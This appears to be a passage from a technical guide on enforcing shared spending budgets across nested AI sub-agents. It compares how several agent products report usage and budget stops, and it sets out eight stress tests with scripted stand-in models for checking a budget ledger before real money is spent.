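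What the parent should do next depends on why a sub-agent stopped. If a sub-agent that crashed and one that used up its budget are both reported as "stopped", the parent may relaunch both, although a retry could help only the one that crashed.

Nested limits make it easy to count a payment more than once. The $28.60 counts against the limits for the trains agent, the travel agent and the whole tree, so adding it up across all three would give $85.80. The ledger should therefore store each payment once and calculate the branch totals from the parent links.

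### Why usage reports fall short

Problems with seeing costs account for 22 of the 110 entries in Khan's catalogue. Khan's two raters agreed on this group more than on any other, with a kappa of 0.78.

A product's usage total may leave out what sub-agents use. ChatGPT's desktop app shows some business and education customers how much each Codex chat has used. According to OpenAI's *Reviewing Work and Codex usage and using Personal Analytics in ChatGPT Desktop*, that figure is an estimate for the main conversation and may not include work by sub-agents. A tree of ten agents could therefore show about the same usage as its orchestrator alone. The missing usage still counts towards the customer's limits, and OpenAI directs customers to their billing records for complete figures.

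The same total may omit images, other tools that OpenAI bills separately, and some background work. It also refreshes only about once a minute. If ten agents each spend $6 an hour, a figure that is a minute old is about $1 too low. That hardly matters for a $120 budget, but it makes the display too slow to enforce a $1 cap.

Docker's tool treats models without a known price as free, so the ledger also leaves out what they cost. A developer can fix this by entering a price in the configuration. An outdated price is harder to notice, because the ledger still shows a plausible amount.

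When a cancelled call leaves no usage record and the system charges the full reservation, it should label the amount as an estimate so that someone can correct it later. Khan also cites four bug reports from Pydantic AI, an agent framework, about usage missing from providers' reports.

Codex updates its shared ledger when a response completes, using the token counts included in the response. A response without those counts would presumably leave the balance unchanged. Such responses do occur. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a November fix that made Codex account for them when deciding whether to shorten a long conversation, but the note doesn't mention the shared budget.

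Even a correct total may be hard to break down. In *Make the Usage tab actually useful*, a user of the coding tool Cursor describes watching the top line of the usage page while an agent launched sub-agents on different models. The model name on that line kept changing, so the user couldn't tell what each sub-agent had cost.

Monitoring can itself use many tokens if a model does it. One entry in Khan's catalogue describes a model that observed an agent's work and used up to 2 million tokens in a single call. The ledger should count such calls too.

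### What Docker and Codex report when a budget runs out

When a run in Docker's tool reaches a budget, the tool emits a `budget_exceeded` event containing the budget's name, the type of limit, the amount used, the maximum and the setting to change. For example, a developer might see that a run used $0.0312 against a $0.0300 limit called `budgets.shell-work.max_cost`. Docker's telemetry also distinguishes these stops from normal finishes.

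In Docker's test reports, a budget stop doesn't count as a failure. Docker's example shows `"passed": true` beside the record of a run that exceeded its limit. A developer who reads only the `passed` field would miss the stop, so an automated check should also read the separate `termination` record.

When the budget runs out, Codex ends an agent's turn with its normal "aborted" event, as the OpenAI developer rka-oai describes in the code change that introduced this behavior. Vaughan notes that an interruption by the user follows the same path. An operator therefore can't tell from the event alone whether the budget ran out or the user stopped the agent.

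| What an operator can see | Docker's agent tool | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of the shared budget | Live, for each budget | Only in reminders to the model |
| Spending by agent | Yes | Usage by thread, in newer versions |
| Reason for a budget stop | A specific event with amounts | The normal "aborted" event |

Vaughan reported in September that Codex had no command for checking the shared balance and no way to notify other software when it changed. Codex does show other usage figures, but they don't include that balance. Nishimura (2026), in *Check token usage from the terminal with /usage added in Codex CLI*, tried a command that shows token use by day, by week and in total. A test version from August added usage for each thread, meaning each agent's conversation, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.148.0-alpha.11* (2026). The release notes that Releasebot collected from 27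 October to 18 November don't mention a display for the shared balance, so Codex probably still lacks one.

An operator can calculate the remaining budget from the usage of every agent in the tree. Codex counts output tokens and any input tokens that the provider hasn't cached (stored from an earlier call). Suppose the limit is 500,000 weighted tokens, with an output weight of 1.0 and an input weight of 0.1. If the agents together have written 150,000 tokens and read 2,100,000 uncached ones, they have used 150,000 + 210,000 = 360,000 weighted tokens, which leaves 140,000.

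Codex's session files can supply the token counts, but as running totals, as ccusage's *Codex CLI Overview (Beta)* explains. If the entries are 10,000, 25,000 and 45,000, the session has used 45,000 tokens, not the sum of 80,000.

Claude Managed Agents provides more direct information. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes `session.usage` events, which it sends as spending accumulates, and a specific `budget_reached` pause.

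None of these stop records can fully replace the payment record above. For example, Docker's stop message identifies the agent, but the documented fields don't include its parent or a launch number.

### Setting up the tests

A developer can test a limit before using it with real money. For the team event, dividing every amount by 100 makes the budget $1.20 and the threshold for the user's approval 50 cents.

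The agents then run on a small program that stands in for the model and returns scripted replies at an invented price of 5 cents each. The budget covers exactly 24 replies, including the orchestrator's. Stand-ins for the sellers accept payments without charging anyone. A scripted model reliably launches forty sub-agents when the test requires it, whereas a real model might launch only three.

The stand-ins keep their own logs, which the developer compares with the ledger after each test. If the two differ, the test has failed even if spending stayed within $1.20. A test can also fail by producing far fewer than 24 replies, since a system that refuses every call never overspends. Each script should stop after 200 replies so that a failed test ends by itself.

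### Eight tests

The expected results below assume a shared budget that reserves the exact cost of each reply. With a split budget, an agent may hold money it doesn't need, so there may be fewer than 24 replies, but there should never be more. Replies are free in the last two tests, so only purchases use up the $1.20.

| Test | Expected result | Sign of failure | Likely design fault |
|---|---|---|---|
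| **Many at once.** Launch 40 sub-agents together. Each asks for two replies. | 24 replies in total | Up to 41 replies, or 81 | 41: the software checks the balance too late. 81: each agent has a fresh budget. |
| **Maximum depth.** Launch a chain of single sub-agents five levels deep. Each agent asks for replies until the system refuses. Then try a sixth level. | 24 replies in total, and no sixth level | 144 replies | Each level has a fresh budget. |
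| **One after another.** Launch a sub-agent, let it use five replies and finish, then launch the next. | Four sub-agents run | A fifth starts work | The software counts only running agents, or returns money already spent. |
| **Restart.** Stop the harness after 12 replies, then start it again. | 12 more replies | 24 more replies | The count exists only in the program's memory. |
| **Resume.** Let a sub-agent use ten replies and finish. Then resume it and let it ask until refused. | 24 replies in total, including the orchestrator's | The resumed agent gets 24 more | The budget belongs to the session and not to the root task. |
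| **Unpriced model.** Give a sub-agent a model that isn't in the price list. | The system refuses to run it, or charges a maximum price set in advance | Replies arrive but the balance doesn't fall | The software treats an unknown price as zero. |
| **Lost reply.** After 90 cents of purchases, the rail company records a 30-cent payment but sends no reply. After the timeout, catering tries to spend 30 cents. | The system refuses the lunch and lists 30 cents as uncertain | The sellers' logs show $1.50 | The software takes a timeout as proof that a payment failed. |
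| **Divided purchase.** Three sub-agents each pay 40 cents towards one boat trip. | The system asks the user before the second payment | All three payments go through without a question | The approval threshold applies to each payment separately. |

In the first test, the stand-in model should wait about five seconds before each reply so that the first requests overlap. If the product runs only six sub-agents at a time, the developer can first spend the balance down to 5 cents, then launch six sub-agents that each request one reply. Only one request should succeed. If all six do, the tree has overspent by 25 cents.

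Many products will fail the first test as written because they let calls in progress finish. Docker, Codex, Claude Managed Agents and GitHub's coding agent Copilot all work this way. GitHub's *Configure a session limit* calls Copilot's limit a "soft cap". Developers using these products have to decide how much overspending is acceptable. In the first test, 41 replies would cost $2.05, but each sub-agent's second request should fail. If any of these requests succeed after the ledger has recorded the first replies, the budget isn't stopping the tree.

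The restart test should run twice, once with the harness stopped between replies and once with it stopped during a reply. The interrupted reply should still count against the budget, because the provider may charge for it.

### Known problems to check first

Going by Docker's documentation, its tool will fail the restart and unpriced-model tests. A developer can lower the limit by hand after a restart and, for unpriced models, either enter the missing prices or add a token limit.

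OpenAI's tests for the Codex budget check that the response that exhausts the budget ends its turn, as does a later response, and that sub-agents draw on the shared ledger. OpenAI doesn't mention restarting or resuming a session in its description of these tests.

When rka-oai proposed the code for the shared ledger in June, an automated reviewer warned that a resumed session would restore its earlier usage figures but not subtract them from the budget. Codex could then report to the model that the full budget remained. OpenAI may have changed this since, and the resume test would show whether the installed version has the problem.

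Rka-oai did address the related case of a user undoing an agent's work. Codex doesn't return the tokens to the budget, because the model has already used them. A developer can confirm this by undoing a turn during any of the first five tests and checking that the balance doesn't rise.

Copilot's documentation gives another reason to run the resume test. GitHub's example program sets a limit of 30 credits when it creates a session and sets 30 again when it resumes the session. The developer should find out whether the second setting allows another 30 credits.

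### What can still go wrong after every test passes

Dummy tools test only the payment routes that the developer has replaced. A real agent might find an account key in a file, use a browser with a saved card, or call a service that bills at the end of the month. Before using real money, the developer should list every account and credential the agents can reach, then remove any the agents don't need or set separate limits on them.

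Scripted replies also can't cover every way a real model may plan. The divided-purchase test uses three payments that are obviously for one item, so a rule that adds up payments by seller would pass it but still miss a trip bought in parts from several sellers. The developer should vary the sellers and descriptions, then repeat the tests with the model that will do the work.

Two agents may overspend only when their requests arrive within a few milliseconds of each other, so the first test needs many runs with different delays. Combined failures can also expose faults. A system might handle a restart or a lost reply on its own but lose the record of an uncertain payment if the server restarts before the receipt arrives.

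The developer should repeat the tests after a new version of the software, a different model or a change in the provider's prices, since any of these can make old results unreliable. The last trial before the real event should use real services with a few dollars on a prepaid account that can't go below zero. When the invoice arrives, the developer can compare it with the ledger line by line.
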